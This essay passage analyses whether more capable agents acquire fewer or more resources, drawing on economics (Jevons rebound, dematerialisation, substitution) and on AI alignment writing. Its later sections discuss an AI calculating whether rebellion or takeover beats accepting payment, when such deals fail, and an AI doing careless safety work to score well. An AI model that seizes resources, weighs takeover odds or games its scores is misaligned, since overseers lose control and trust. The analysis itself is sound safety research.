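A computer in deep space uses less energy but needs a much larger radiator, so an agent that builds one still has reason to acquire resources. Some writers, however, have expected technology to reduce the need for energy, matter and space all at once. If they are right, an agent could have less reason to acquire anything as it becomes more capable.

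### Fuller, Simon and Smart

In 1938, the American inventor Buckminster Fuller coined the word "ephemeralization" for technology's ability to do more and more with less and less, until it can do everything with nothing. One of his examples was Henry Ford's assembly line, which made better products at lower cost. A more recent example is the mobile phone, which outperforms computers that once filled rooms.

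If Fuller was right, the resources needed for any given output keep falling, so an agent that wanted a fixed output would need to acquire less and less. But Fuller expected ephemeralization to give a growing population ever-higher living standards, which means total output grows too. Total resource use falls only if efficiency grows faster than output, which Fuller's idea doesn't establish. Resource use also can't fall to "nothing" for any computer that erases information, because Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each bit erased.

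Julian Simon argued that a shortage raises the price of a resource, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, find substitutes or waste less. Their discoveries outlast the shortage, so he thought people often end up better off than if it had never happened. Simon therefore expected shortages to end, but that doesn't mean people will use less. If someone finds a cheaper way to mine copper, the shortage ends because people dig up more copper.

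Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, summarises the futurist John Smart's conjecture that a universal process guides advanced civilisations towards ever denser, smaller and more efficient uses of space, time, energy and matter, and finally to something like a black hole. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, writes that advanced intelligence everywhere "may be developmentally-fated to venture into inner space". The conjecture predicts that a very capable agent would stop expanding outward, which would also explain why we see no aliens.

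Part of the case for the conjecture is physical. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, notes that very small systems avoid the long signal delays imposed by the speed of light. Light crosses a one-metre computer in about 3 nanoseconds but takes more than eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun. An agent that spread a single train of thought across the solar system would spend nearly all its time waiting for signals.

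That is a good reason to make each computer small, but not to make only one. Two dense computers working on separate problems do twice as much work as one, however long they take to exchange results. Each also takes matter to build and energy to run. Density therefore affects how an agent arranges its resources more than how many it wants, unless everything it values depends on one tightly connected computation.

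Smart also compares civilisations to developing organisms. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes a paper in which he calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures", which he expects to be very rare. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has removed most of the genes that made them fail. No similar process has selected civilisations for turning inward, and those that expand would leave more descendants. Even rare exceptions may matter, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a single expanding civilisation could reach hundreds of millions of galaxies.

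### Jevons and the rebound effect

Economists have long studied the question Fuller left unanswered, whether output grows faster than efficiency. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption, because they would make steam power cheaper and people would use it for more purposes.

Suppose a factory burns 100 tonnes of coal a year, and then the efficiency of its engine doubles. The same work now takes 50 tonnes. But work also costs half as much, if coal is the only cost and its price stays the same, so the factory will probably want more work done. The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much more. It is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, halving the cost multiplies the amount of work by 2^ε, and coal use becomes

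100 × 2^ε / 2 = 100 × 2^(ε−1) tonnes.

The rebound effect is the part of the expected 50-tonne saving that the factory loses because it uses its engine more:

| Elasticity (ε) | Work done | Coal used (tonnes) | Change in coal use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | −50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 71 | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 141 | +41% | 183% |

Economists call a rebound of more than 100% backfire. Jevons predicted backfire for coal, so his argument needs an elasticity above 1.

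In the one-input model of an agent, the elasticity is 1/γ, where γ is the curvature of the agent's goal. This is because, at a constant cost per unit, an agent with technology A acquires an amount of the resource proportional to A^(1/γ−1). Backfire therefore happens when γ is below 1, which is also when technology and the resource are complements, so in this model measuring the rebound tests for complementarity.

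Energy measurements mostly suggest a large rebound without backfire. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed studies that used very different methods and counted different mechanisms. The studies' results were broadly consistent, and the reviewers concluded that economy-wide rebound may offset more than half of the expected savings. An improvement that engineers expect to cut energy use by 10% might therefore cut it by less than 5%. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found little support for backfire overall.

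This counts against the premise that invention makes resources more valuable, at least for inventions that only save energy. For small improvements, the rebound equals ε, so a rebound of one half corresponds to a γ of about 2, well into the range where technology and resources are substitutes. If the premise holds for energy in real economies, other kinds of invention must be the reason.

However, Gillingham and colleagues say that economists have a limited understanding of rebound across the whole economy, particularly rebound through further innovation and productivity growth. For an agent that makes its own inventions, this is the kind of rebound that matters most. Brockway and Sorrell (2021), in *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half*, note that energy efficiency can raise productivity and contribute to growth. An agent that put the energy it saved into research, and found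 new uses for energy as a result, could end up consuming more than before, and a study of the original saving might miss most of the increase.

### Has any material become less needed?

Dematerialisation means using less material to produce something useful. It can be relative, when material use grows more slowly than the economy, or absolute, when material use falls. Only absolute dematerialisation would mean that technology had replaced resource acquisition. Economists make the same distinction about decoupling growth from resource use.

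Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, add economic growth to the rebound calculation. Let k be the yearly rate at which technology reduces the material needed for a given function, such as storing a megabyte. If population grows at rate n and income per person at rate y, total use of the material grows at

n − k + ε(k + y).

For simplicity, demand is assumed to respond equally to lower prices and higher incomes, with elasticity ε. If population grows 1% a year (n), income per person grows 3% (y) and ε is 0.5, material use falls only if technology improves by more than 5% a year. At ε = 0.9 the threshold is 37% a year, and at ε = 1 no rate of improvement is enough.

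Magee and Devezas tested whether real technologies dematerialise, using price and production data for 57 of them, from ammonia to wind turbines. They measured k by the fall in price and calculated ε from the growth in production. None of the 57 was dematerialising, not even the fastest-improving. Hard disks improved at a continuous rate of about 65% a year, but production grew at the same rate.

The test is less informative than one would expect from the number of cases. The published figures always calculate growth in material use as growth in production minus k, plus 2% for population growth. This probably counts population twice, because production figures normally include what a growing population buys. Without the extra 2%, growth in material use is exactly zero for hard disks and transistors and still positive in the other 55 cases. The method also attributes all growth in demand to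 prices and incomes. This gives one wind turbine series an elasticity of 7.7, a figure that more plausibly reflects other causes, such as government support.

Production of all 40 chemicals and metals in the data was growing, by between 3% and 28% a year. These products are themselves materials, so producing more of them means using more material, however cheaply firms make them.

The data for those 40 end in 1972 or earlier, so Magee and Devezas also looked at 69 materials from 1960 to 2010. The use of six had fallen: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, tellurium, thallium and wool. They attribute four of the declines to legal restrictions on toxic materials. The other two, tellurium and wool, were probably cases of substitution, and the growth in synthetic fibres more than made up for the decline in wool. As with Chilean nitrate, people switched to other materials without needing less material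 overall.

Silicon is perhaps the best test of ephemeralization. Transistors now contain far less silicon than they did in 1968. Magee and Devezas estimate that silicon use would have grown at least 100,000 times as much since 1970 if transistors had stayed the same size. Silicon use still rose by 345%, and much of the increase came from uses outside electronics. The economy grew by 472%, so silicon use fell only relative to the size of the economy.

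Whole economies show a similar pattern. Magee and Devezas cite work by Pulselli and colleagues on 99 countries that found no evidence of dematerialisation in any of them. None of this shows that efficiency *caused* the growth in material use, because populations and incomes were growing too. Separating the causes requires very long records, such as Fouquet and Pearson's history of lighting in the United Kingdom, and few exist. Magee and Devezas quote Sorrell's remark that the difficulty of obtaining such records partly explains why so little research has investigated cause and effect.

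### Can capital and knowledge stand in for resources?

Past growth in resource use doesn't prove that economic growth needs more resources. People may have used more because resources were cheap, and may have been able to manage with much less. *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production* (Couix 2019) traces a dispute about this from the 1970s to the 1990s. The economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz were opposed by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wanted economics to respect thermodynamics, and his former student Herman Daly.

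Solow asked whether an economy with a finite stock of some essential resource could keep up the same consumption forever. He used the Cobb–Douglas function

Q = K^a × R^b × L^c,

where Q is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, R is the amount of the resource used each year, L is labour, and the exponents add up to 1. With a constant population, he found that it could, provided that a is greater than b. The economy uses a little less of the resource each year and makes up for it with more capital.

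Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. Each time resource use halves, the economy needs 26% more capital to produce the same output. After ten halvings, it produces as much as before with about a thousandth of the resource and ten times the capital. Better technology makes this easier. In Stiglitz's version, where technology raises output at a constant rate λ, the economy can sustain consumption per person even if the population grows forever, as long as it grows more slowly than λ/b. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology needs to raise output by just over 0.1% a year.

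Daly thought this was absurd. By this function, he wrote, we could make a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens. Georgescu-Roegen had argued earlier that resources are the material that capital and labour transform in production. More capital can reduce waste of resources, but it can't replace them.

*Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz* (Stiglitz, 1997) replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not in physical units. A drinks can holds as much as it did a few years earlier but contains far less aluminium. A calculator weighing a few ounces does the work of old calculating machines that weighed many pounds. More precise machines, made from abundant materials, can also reduce the waste of scarce ones. Stiglitz added that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years, and that nobody took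 their infinite limits seriously.

Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz chose the Cobb–Douglas function largely because it was familiar and easy to solve, and past data can't show that it would still apply when resources are nearly gone. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit and consumption must eventually fall. Georgescu-Roegen relied on Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, which doesn't directly apply to most production. Limiting the mass of goods also doesn't limit their value to people.

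Whether technology lets an agent manage with fewer resources may depend on what the agent values. Daly's argument applies to an agent that wants paperclips, because each paperclip needs a minimum amount of metal that no service can replace. An agent that wants good novels is closer to the case Stiglitz describes, since a better novel needn't use more paper, though the agent would still need resources to think of one. Stiglitz's argument also covers only a limited period, so it is less useful for an agent that might plan for millions of years.

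Even if Solow and Stiglitz were completely right that an economy can get by with less of a resource, an agent would still have a reason to acquire more of it. They didn't ask whether more would be useful. With the Cobb–Douglas function, the resource's marginal product (the output added by one more unit) is b×Q/R, where Q is output, R is resource use and b is the resource's exponent. If capital replaces nearly all of the resource, so that output stays constant while resource use falls to a thousandth of its original level, that marginal product rises about a thousandfold.

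### How fast substitution happens

The dispute was mostly about what is possible in the long run. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) estimates that the United States could hardly replace fossil energy with capital and labour in the short run, but could replace a good deal of it in the long run by inventing ways to use less.

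The short-run result comes from comparing energy prices with spending on energy. Energy's share of output rose and fell almost in step with its price, because firms mostly just paid more for energy when it suddenly became expensive. If they could easily have switched to other inputs, they would have bought much less energy, and its share would have changed little. The 2019 working paper of the same title estimates the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs at about 0.05 with one statistical method and about 0.005 with another.

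The long-run result comes from estimating how much energy-saving technology must have improved to explain the data. The technology improved by only 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973, then by 2.54% a year after the 1973 oil shock, a roughly 2.5-fold improvement by 2009. This measure would also pick up a shift from manufacturing to services, but growth also sped up within manufacturing, though less sharply.

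Invention can replace a scarce resource, as Simon expected, but it takes years and uses research effort that could have gone elsewhere. While energy-saving technology improved faster, other technology improved more slowly. Hassler and colleagues treat total research effort as fixed, so in their model, faster improvement in energy efficiency always slows improvement in something else.

That trade-off keeps energy from becoming unimportant. In the model, researchers work on saving energy only while it brings more benefit than other research, so they turn to other work when energy is plentiful and return when it is scarce. The working paper estimates that spending on fossil energy would settle at around 7% of output. Without this response, it would go to 100% because energy would limit all production. An agent that divided its research sensibly would show the same pattern, and more energy would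 remain useful to it for as long as it wanted more output.

American consumption of fossil energy also rose throughout the postwar period despite better efficiency, though more slowly from the early 1970s. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) offers an explanation based on a model of the world economy. In the model, people use little of a resource while it is still abundant because they have few machines and skills to use it with, and they use more as they accumulate both. Here capital and skill, rather than technology, complement the resource, and this effect can outweigh resource-saving invention for a long time. The model was built with this pattern in mind, so it shows that the explanation is consistent, not that it is correct.

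### Cheaper tokens and more chips

AI provides a current test of Jevons's argument because its efficiency has improved far faster than that of steam engines. The price of using language models has fallen steeply, about 500-fold in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, yet companies have kept building data centres. The cost of producing one more token still depends on physical resources, namely processors, memory bandwidth and energy, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the supply of hardware for running models to keep growing, though more slowly than efficiency.

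By their estimates, efficiency grows tenfold a year and hardware 2.5-fold. If cheaper tokens were the only reason for the extra hardware, demand would need an elasticity of about 1.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. At that elasticity, efficiency gains would increase total hardware use, which is the backfire Jevons predicted for coal.

But cheaper tokens are clearly not the only reason demand for hardware is growing. Models can also do things they couldn't before, more people have heard of them, and companies build partly for demand they expect later. If the true elasticity were 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the hardware needed by about two-thirds. Other factors would then have to raise the need for hardware about eightfold a year to produce the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. In that case, chips would be valuable more because of inventions that add uses for them than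 because of cheaper tokens.

Direct evidence on elasticity is limited and mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service offering access to many models, reports that demand is inelastic overall. It also reports some evidence of Jevons's paradox, in which people use very cheap, fast models for many more tasks and consume more tokens in total.

The two findings are compatible. The study takes the inelastic demand to mean that many users will pay more for quality. A business that needs a reliable model won't switch to a worse one to save money, but it might still use its chosen model ten times as much if the price fell. Rebound depends only on this increase in use.

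Elasticity also seems to differ between uses. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes demand as very sensitive to price among independent developers, less so in business software, and hardly sensitive in self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, though it gives no estimates. If demand shifts toward the less sensitive uses, as the paper suggests it may, further savings would reduce the need for chips more than they do now, unless new uses keep appearing.

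### From an economy to one agent

Several causes of growing resource use in economies may not apply to a single agent. In an example from Magee and Devezas, technology improves by 5% a year with an elasticity of 0.5, and material use stays constant because growth in population and income cancels the saving. By their formula, an agent with the same technology and elasticity but without that growth would use 2.5% less material each year. Rising consumption in economies therefore doesn't by itself show that a more capable agent would acquire more.

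But an agent's means will probably grow as it becomes more capable, because its other inventions let it produce more. This affects its demand for resources much as a higher income affects a household's. If those inventions raised its means by 10% a year, the agent in this example would use 2.5% more material each year instead of 2.5% less. A software agent could also copy itself, which would bring back something like population growth.

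The elasticity is even less likely to carry over. People want only a limited amount of most of what energy provides. Someone with a warm house doesn't want it twice as warm because heating has become cheaper, and people have limited time to drive. The moderate rebound that economists measure partly reflects limits like these. An agent that values every digit of pi equally has no such limit. In the one-input model, with a fixed cost per unit of energy, it would acquire as much energy as it could if each unit produced more value than it cost, and none otherwise. A new algorithm could therefore move the agent from acquiring no energy to acquiring as much as it could.

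When some households save fuel, its price tends to fall, and other people burn some of what was saved. An agent that controls its own supply doesn't face this price effect, but if it has several projects, it can use energy saved on one for the others. It could also leave that energy unused, which no single household can decide for everyone, but it would need a goal that gave it some reason to.

At least some of the slowness of substitution probably carries over, because it comes from equipment as well as from people. A furnace built to run on gas needs gas, however clever its owner. An agent might redesign its machines much faster than American industry did after 1973, but a sudden loss of energy would still stop much of its work until it had rebuilt them. So even an agent that expects to invent its way out of any shortage has some reason to keep a reserve.

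## Goals, costs and timing: when a more capable agent acquires more

Keeping a reserve against shortages is a reason to acquire resources, but perhaps not a strong one. Whether the reason gets stronger as an agent becomes more capable depends partly on what "stronger" means. It could mean that:

- each further unit of a resource is worth more to the agent;
- the agent acquires a larger quantity;
- it devotes a larger share of its effort to acquisition; or
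- it accepts greater costs or risks to acquire resources.

An increase in one of these doesn't guarantee an increase in the others.

### Wanting each unit less and taking more

Recall that in the one-input model, an agent acquires

R = (A^(1−γ)/q)^(1/γ)

units of a resource if each further unit costs q. Suppose γ is 2 and A doubles. One more unit is then worth half as much to the agent as before, and the agent acquires about 29% less. But the same progress might also make resources easier to collect. If q falls to a quarter of its old level, the agent acquires 41% more than it did originally.

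What the agent gives up in total is q × R, which works out as (A/q)^((1−γ)/γ). When A doubles and q falls to a quarter, the changes are:

| γ | Value of one more unit, at the old holdings | Quantity acquired | Total given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 32 | × 8 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 4 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.35 |
| 3 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 0.25 |

At γ = 2, the agent gets more of the resource while giving up 65% less for it. Someone else who needs the same energy will care mostly about how much the agent takes. An agent with little interest in more energy may still take it if doing so is easy enough.

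The share of effort spent on acquisition and the value of another unit of the resource can also change separately. In the earlier example with 10 units of effort, doubling the productivity of research doubled the value of another unit but left effort evenly split between research and acquisition. At technological maturity, the share going to acquisition rises even though the value of another unit has stopped rising.

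Suppose a risky gamble would either quadruple an agent's resources or halve them. An agent with a linear goal should accept if its chance of winning is above 14%. The threshold is 33% for a logarithmic goal and 57% for γ = 2. Better technology doesn't change these thresholds if γ is constant, because doubling A doubles output whether the agent wins or loses. But it could improve the agent's chance of winning. If that chance rose from 30% to 60%, the agent with γ = 2 would start to accept the gamble, although it would be no more willing to take risks than before.

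### Goals with and without a limit

With a linear goal, the agent acquires either as much as it can or nothing, as in the earlier pi example. With a logarithmic goal, the formula reduces to R = 1/q, so the agent acquires more only when each unit requires less sacrifice, and its total sacrifice stays the same.

When an agent's goal is capped, it is harder to predict whether greater capability will lead it to acquire more. Suppose the pi-computing agent wants exactly 314 trillion digits, which would use about 4,300 kilowatt-hours, but it can get at most 3,000 and an incomplete run is worthless to it. It then has no use for electricity until it finds a better method. Doubling its efficiency makes the run possible and gives it a reason to acquire 2,150 kilowatt-hours. After the next doubling, it needs only 1,075.

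Something similar happens when a goal approaches its limit gradually. Suppose output Y is worth 1 − e^(−Y), which can get close to 1 but never reach it. With Y = AR, the agent acquires the resource until A × e^(−AR) falls to the cost q, so

R = ln(A/q)/A.

With q at 0.1, the agent acquires nothing at A = 0.1, 3.5 units at A = 0.2, 2.3 at A = 1 and 0.46 at A = 10. Early inventions make the resource worth acquiring, and later ones reduce how much of it the agent needs. The curvature of this goal equals output, Y, so technology and the resource are complements while output is below 1 and substitutes above it.

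Lowering the cost of acquisition has little effect on how much such an agent acquires once it is close to its limit. For the agent to keep acquiring 2.3 units at A = 10, the cost would have to fall to a hundred-millionth of its original level. If the cost were zero, though, the agent would keep acquiring more indefinitely.

### Thirty-two paperclips and one planet

Bostrom argues that if acquiring resources costs an agent almost nothing, it might acquire them without limit even if its final goal is only "to make 32 paperclips". Once it had made the paperclips, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, then check again. Capping the number of paperclips doesn't prevent this because the agent maximises expected utility, so any increase in the chance of success is an improvement.

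How long the agent keeps checking for mistakes depends on the resources each check uses. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check finds and fixes nine-tenths of any mistakes that remain. If the resources for one check are worth a billionth as much to the agent as success, it stops after six checks. If each check used a thousandth of those resources, the agent would do only three more. If every check relies on the same faulty measuring device, even the early ones may be of little use, though the agent might then want a different device.

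Bostrom's condition is that acquiring resources has "no relevant cost" for the agent and that no other action has higher expected utility. This may be easier to meet for an agent with only one aim. An agent that cares only about paperclips loses nothing it values by cutting down a forest, and it has no other work to neglect. The main remaining drawback is the chance that acquiring resources will endanger the paperclips, for example by provoking someone who would destroy them.

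A second aim would stop the agent from acquiring more resources only if acquiring them interfered with that aim, as it would if the aim were to use little energy or leave other people's property alone. If the agent instead also wanted to compute digits of pi, it would stop checking paperclips sooner but start acquiring resources to compute pi.

In Bostrom's other example, an agent that cares only about its home planet would use distant resources for defence and planning. The planning argument is weaker for resources that are farther away. The agent would wait at least 2,000 years for a reply from a computer 1,000 light years away, so it would usually do better with one nearby. It could bring distant matter home, but that takes energy.

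Defence could justify much more expansion. If no other agents exist, the agent needs only enough resources to deal with natural dangers. If it may have rivals, the amount it needs depends on what they have, and taking distant resources also keeps those resources from them, so there may be no fixed amount that is enough.

Bostrom also argues that an agent that cares less about the distant future wouldn't necessarily stop expanding. Resources gained 100 million years from now may be worth almost nothing to the agent today, but the same is true of the resources it would use to send a probe shortly before then. Discounting therefore lowers the ratio of resources gained to resources used by the same factor whenever the probe is sent, though that factor can be very large. If the agent discounts the future by 1% a year and each voyage takes 1,000 years, a probe must bring in about 21,000 times the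 resources used to send it to be worth sending.

One exception Bostrom gives is an agent that starts after rivals have secured everything within reach. More energy might be extremely valuable to it, but it couldn't take any without a fight. He says that uncertainty about whether other powerful agents exist complicates the argument in ways we don't yet fully understand. An agent might also choose not to develop some technologies. One of Bostrom's examples is a world government that avoids inventions that could help rebels. If it avoided self-replicating probes for that reason, distant resources would remain hard to acquire.

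### Does abundance make fighting less worthwhile?

When other parties want the same resources, an agent has to consider how they will respond. In *Paretotopian goal alignment*, Eric Drexler (2024) argues that the prospect of much greater resources could reduce conflict over how to divide them. His main example is a thousandfold expansion shared between two parties who value resources logarithmically.

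Suppose each party starts with half a unit. If the total grows by 50% and they split it equally, each gains ln 1.5, or 0.41. A party that grabs 90% of the new total gains 0.99, more than twice as much. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each a gain of 6.91, and grabbing 90% raises that only to 7.50.

The grab adds 0.59 in both cases, because under a logarithmic goal a given ratio is worth the same at every scale. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges this in a footnote, but argues that most people would care far more about doubling a $100,000 income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, so the value they place on an outcome depends on where they start. That is plausible for people, but an artificial agent with a fixed logarithmic goal would not share this preference.

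The argument can still work for such an agent because of what it could lose. If a failed attempt to seize more resources would leave it with only its original resources, it should try after a 50% expansion if its chance of success is above 41%. After a thousandfold expansion, the chance must be above 92%. For an agent with a linear goal, the threshold rises less, from 29% to 56%.

This depends on how bad failure is. If the loser of a fight still gets 10% of the larger total, an agent with a logarithmic goal needs a 73% chance of success to prefer fighting, however large the total is. Drexler also says it is important that the parties make one decision covering the whole expansion. If the total grew by 50% at a time and the parties renegotiated at every step, each step could be as tempting as the first.

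The parties in this example don't acquire less. In a 2018 talk, Drexler included energy on the scale of the solar system, about 10²⁶ watts, among realistic possibilities. Abundance could therefore make an agent less willing to fight for a larger share even as it acquires far more than before.

Some motives don't fit the argument well. Drexler grants that competition for status limits how far goals can align, and he calls a desire for power over others "problematic". An agent that feared attack would also still care about its share of resources. Drexler thinks defences could let parties with unequal resources live safely together, but he says this needs further investigation.

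### Agents that avoid gambling with resources

Drexler's argument relies on agents having certain goals, which they may not have. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have a goal of this kind. The systems would value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, and so would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If a system had goals its developers didn't intend, the developers could pay it to cooperate instead of trying to take over.

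The proposed utility function for wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. By this function, even control of the universe is worth no more than 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A promise of about $394 is enough to make cooperation worth more. An AI with a linear goal and the same 50% chance would want more than half the universe, even if it fully trusted the promise.

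Forethought accepts that these systems would still prefer more resources to fewer. It suspects that training an AI not to care about resources at all would be very difficult, because resources help with almost any goal and the AI would need to acquire them in many training tasks. It therefore proposes limiting how much risk the AI will take to get them.

This approach can fail if the AI becomes more capable. If the AI is 95% sure of being paid, about $75 is enough when its chance of a successful rebellion is 50%, about $294 at 90%, and about $455 at 94%. At 95% or above, no payment is enough, even though the AI is no less averse to risk. Forethought acknowledges that its approach wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly certain of success, and hopes that deals with less powerful systems would help people make later ones safe.

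Forethought also argues that an agent with diminishing utility won't necessarily try less hard as it acquires more. In its view, differences in utility only describe which gambles an agent prefers, so an AI could be very cautious about risk and still work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth. The acquisition formula therefore needs the further assumption that the agent compares the value of output with what it gives up to acquire resources on the same scale. An agent that uses energy to acquire energy, and faces no risk, should keep acquiring as long as it gets back more than it uses, however quickly its utility diminishes.

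Caution can even be a reason to seek control. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in the world might dislike the unpredictable effects of leaving others in charge. Forethought concludes that slightly higher pay would outweigh this concern. A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing utility is also necessary to stop AI systems from using up the world's resources to check their work. For that, the AI would have to value the resources it leaves unused. Diminishing utility for paperclips wouldn't be enough, because the 32-paperclip agent already gains nothing from a 33rd.

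Current models are much less cautious than the proposed function. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average payoff that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rises from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's rises from 10% to 24%, while GPT 5.6 Sol's starts at zero and reaches about 8%. Two smaller or older open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stay close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

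By comparison, an AI with Forethought's function would value a 50% chance of $20 million at about $69. If the models faced that gamble and ignored any other wealth, a 15% premium would imply a γ of about 0.2 and a 24% premium about 0.3. Both values are well below 1, where technology and resources are complements. But a model's answers about large hypothetical sums are weak evidence of what it would do with real resources.

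Developers can't safely test whether an AI would pass up a real chance to take over, so they would have to train it to be cautious with small gambles and hope the caution carries over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3 8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Forethought reports that the caution carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to extremely high stakes.

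Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a different way to use limited goals, which is to have developers give an AI some of the unintended things it wants if these take few resources to provide and the AI hasn't behaved dangerously. The central case is an AI that mostly wants to help but does careless safety work because it also wants to score well. This would work best if the AI wants a high score now. If it wants to be certain of high scores forever, it has the same reason to keep acquiring resources as the agent that keeps checking its paperclips.

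### Waiting for a faster ship

An agent that will eventually want more resources may not want them now. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, analyses when travellers should leave for the stars if ships keep getting faster. People who leave early may find that others who left later have overtaken them and settled their destination, although travellers must leave eventually if they are to arrive at all.

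Suppose a voyage would take 1,000 years today, and ships get 1% faster each year. Travellers who leave after t years arrive at about year

t + 1,000 × e^(−0.01t).

| Year of departure | Length of voyage (years) | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 368 | 468 |
| 200 | 135 | 335 |
| 230 | 100 | 330 |
| 300 | 50 | 350 |
| 400 | 18 | 418 |

The best time to leave is after about 230 years. By then the voyage takes 100 years, so waiting one more year shortens it by only one year. In general, when speed grows at rate g, travellers should leave once the voyage takes 1/g years.

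Kennedy's own example is a voyage of six light years to Barnard's Star. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he finds that with growth of 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, on a voyage that takes 145 years. If speed grew by 1.4% a year, the simple rule would give a voyage of about 71 years. The longer voyage makes sense if 1.4% is the growth in available energy. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so speed would grow only about half as fast as energy, and the rule would give about 143 years.

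The speed of light limits how long it can be worth waiting. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, considers probes that could reach Alpha Centauri in 20 years. By the simple rule, waiting would be worthwhile only if speeds were growing by more than 5% a year. Since the star is more than four light years away, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would shorten the trip by less than 16 years.

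While it waits, the agent improves its ships instead of collecting distant resources, and arrives sooner as a result. But this assumes that the ships can improve without further acquisition. If research needs more energy and matter than the agent has, the agent must first acquire more nearby. Kennedy also advises against delaying in the hope of a breakthrough. A closing passage quoted by Centauri Dreams describes overall growth as the sum of many sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the rate suddenly.

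Competition doesn't always make it better to leave earlier. According to *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013), travellers who leave at the best time arrive before anyone who leaves earlier or later, so a rival with the same technology can't get there first by rushing. A rival could arrive first if its ships improve faster or if it has already set out from somewhere closer. If launches take few resources, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, an agent could send a slow probe now and a fast one later instead of choosing between them.

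An agent loses more by waiting when the resource is disappearing. Suppose an agent already has the ships it needs, and waiting would only let it use a distant stock of energy better. If its technology improves by 1% each year but 2% of the stock decays or is taken by others each year, waiting would reduce the agent's output. It might do best to secure the stock immediately and use it later.

### Acquire now, compute later?

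Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations might do this on a vast scale. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, we see no aliens because most are waiting for the universe to cool.

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls in proportion to temperature. As the universe expands, the radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 kelvin now to about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ kelvin over 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By this reasoning, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy and used then, could power about 100 times as much computing as the mass of the whole observable universe converted and used now.

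The civilisations would still expand early because the universe's accelerating expansion will carry most matter out of reach. Groups of galaxies will become isolated from each other in roughly 100 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation might first move distant matter towards home, using up much of it as fuel. It could end up with about 2,700 times the original mass of its supercluster (a large group of galaxies), or far less if it couldn't use gas and dark matter to power the move. It would also have to leave machines on guard while it slept, because a newcomer could otherwise take everything.

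For an agent with a linear goal, a 10³⁰-fold gain is worth a wait of 1.4 trillion years only if the yearly chance of losing everything is below about 1 in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would face little danger and could pause its own thinking, so that the wait would seem instantaneous. Pausing would address impatience, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of theft.

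The effect on acquisition again depends on the goal. Cooling would work like a resource-saving invention, so it would make each joule more valuable only to an agent with γ below 1. Sandberg and colleagues note that civilisations with bounded goals might be content to stay at home and wait, although expansive neighbours would make this risky.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting contains a mistake. Erasing information moves entropy, or disorder, somewhere else, and today's universe is full of matter far from equilibrium that can absorb it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy must go into the background radiation, where disposing of it takes less energy as the radiation cools.

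For example, a civilisation with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold object. It can continue until both are at the same temperature. With ideal engines, the number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, so it gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

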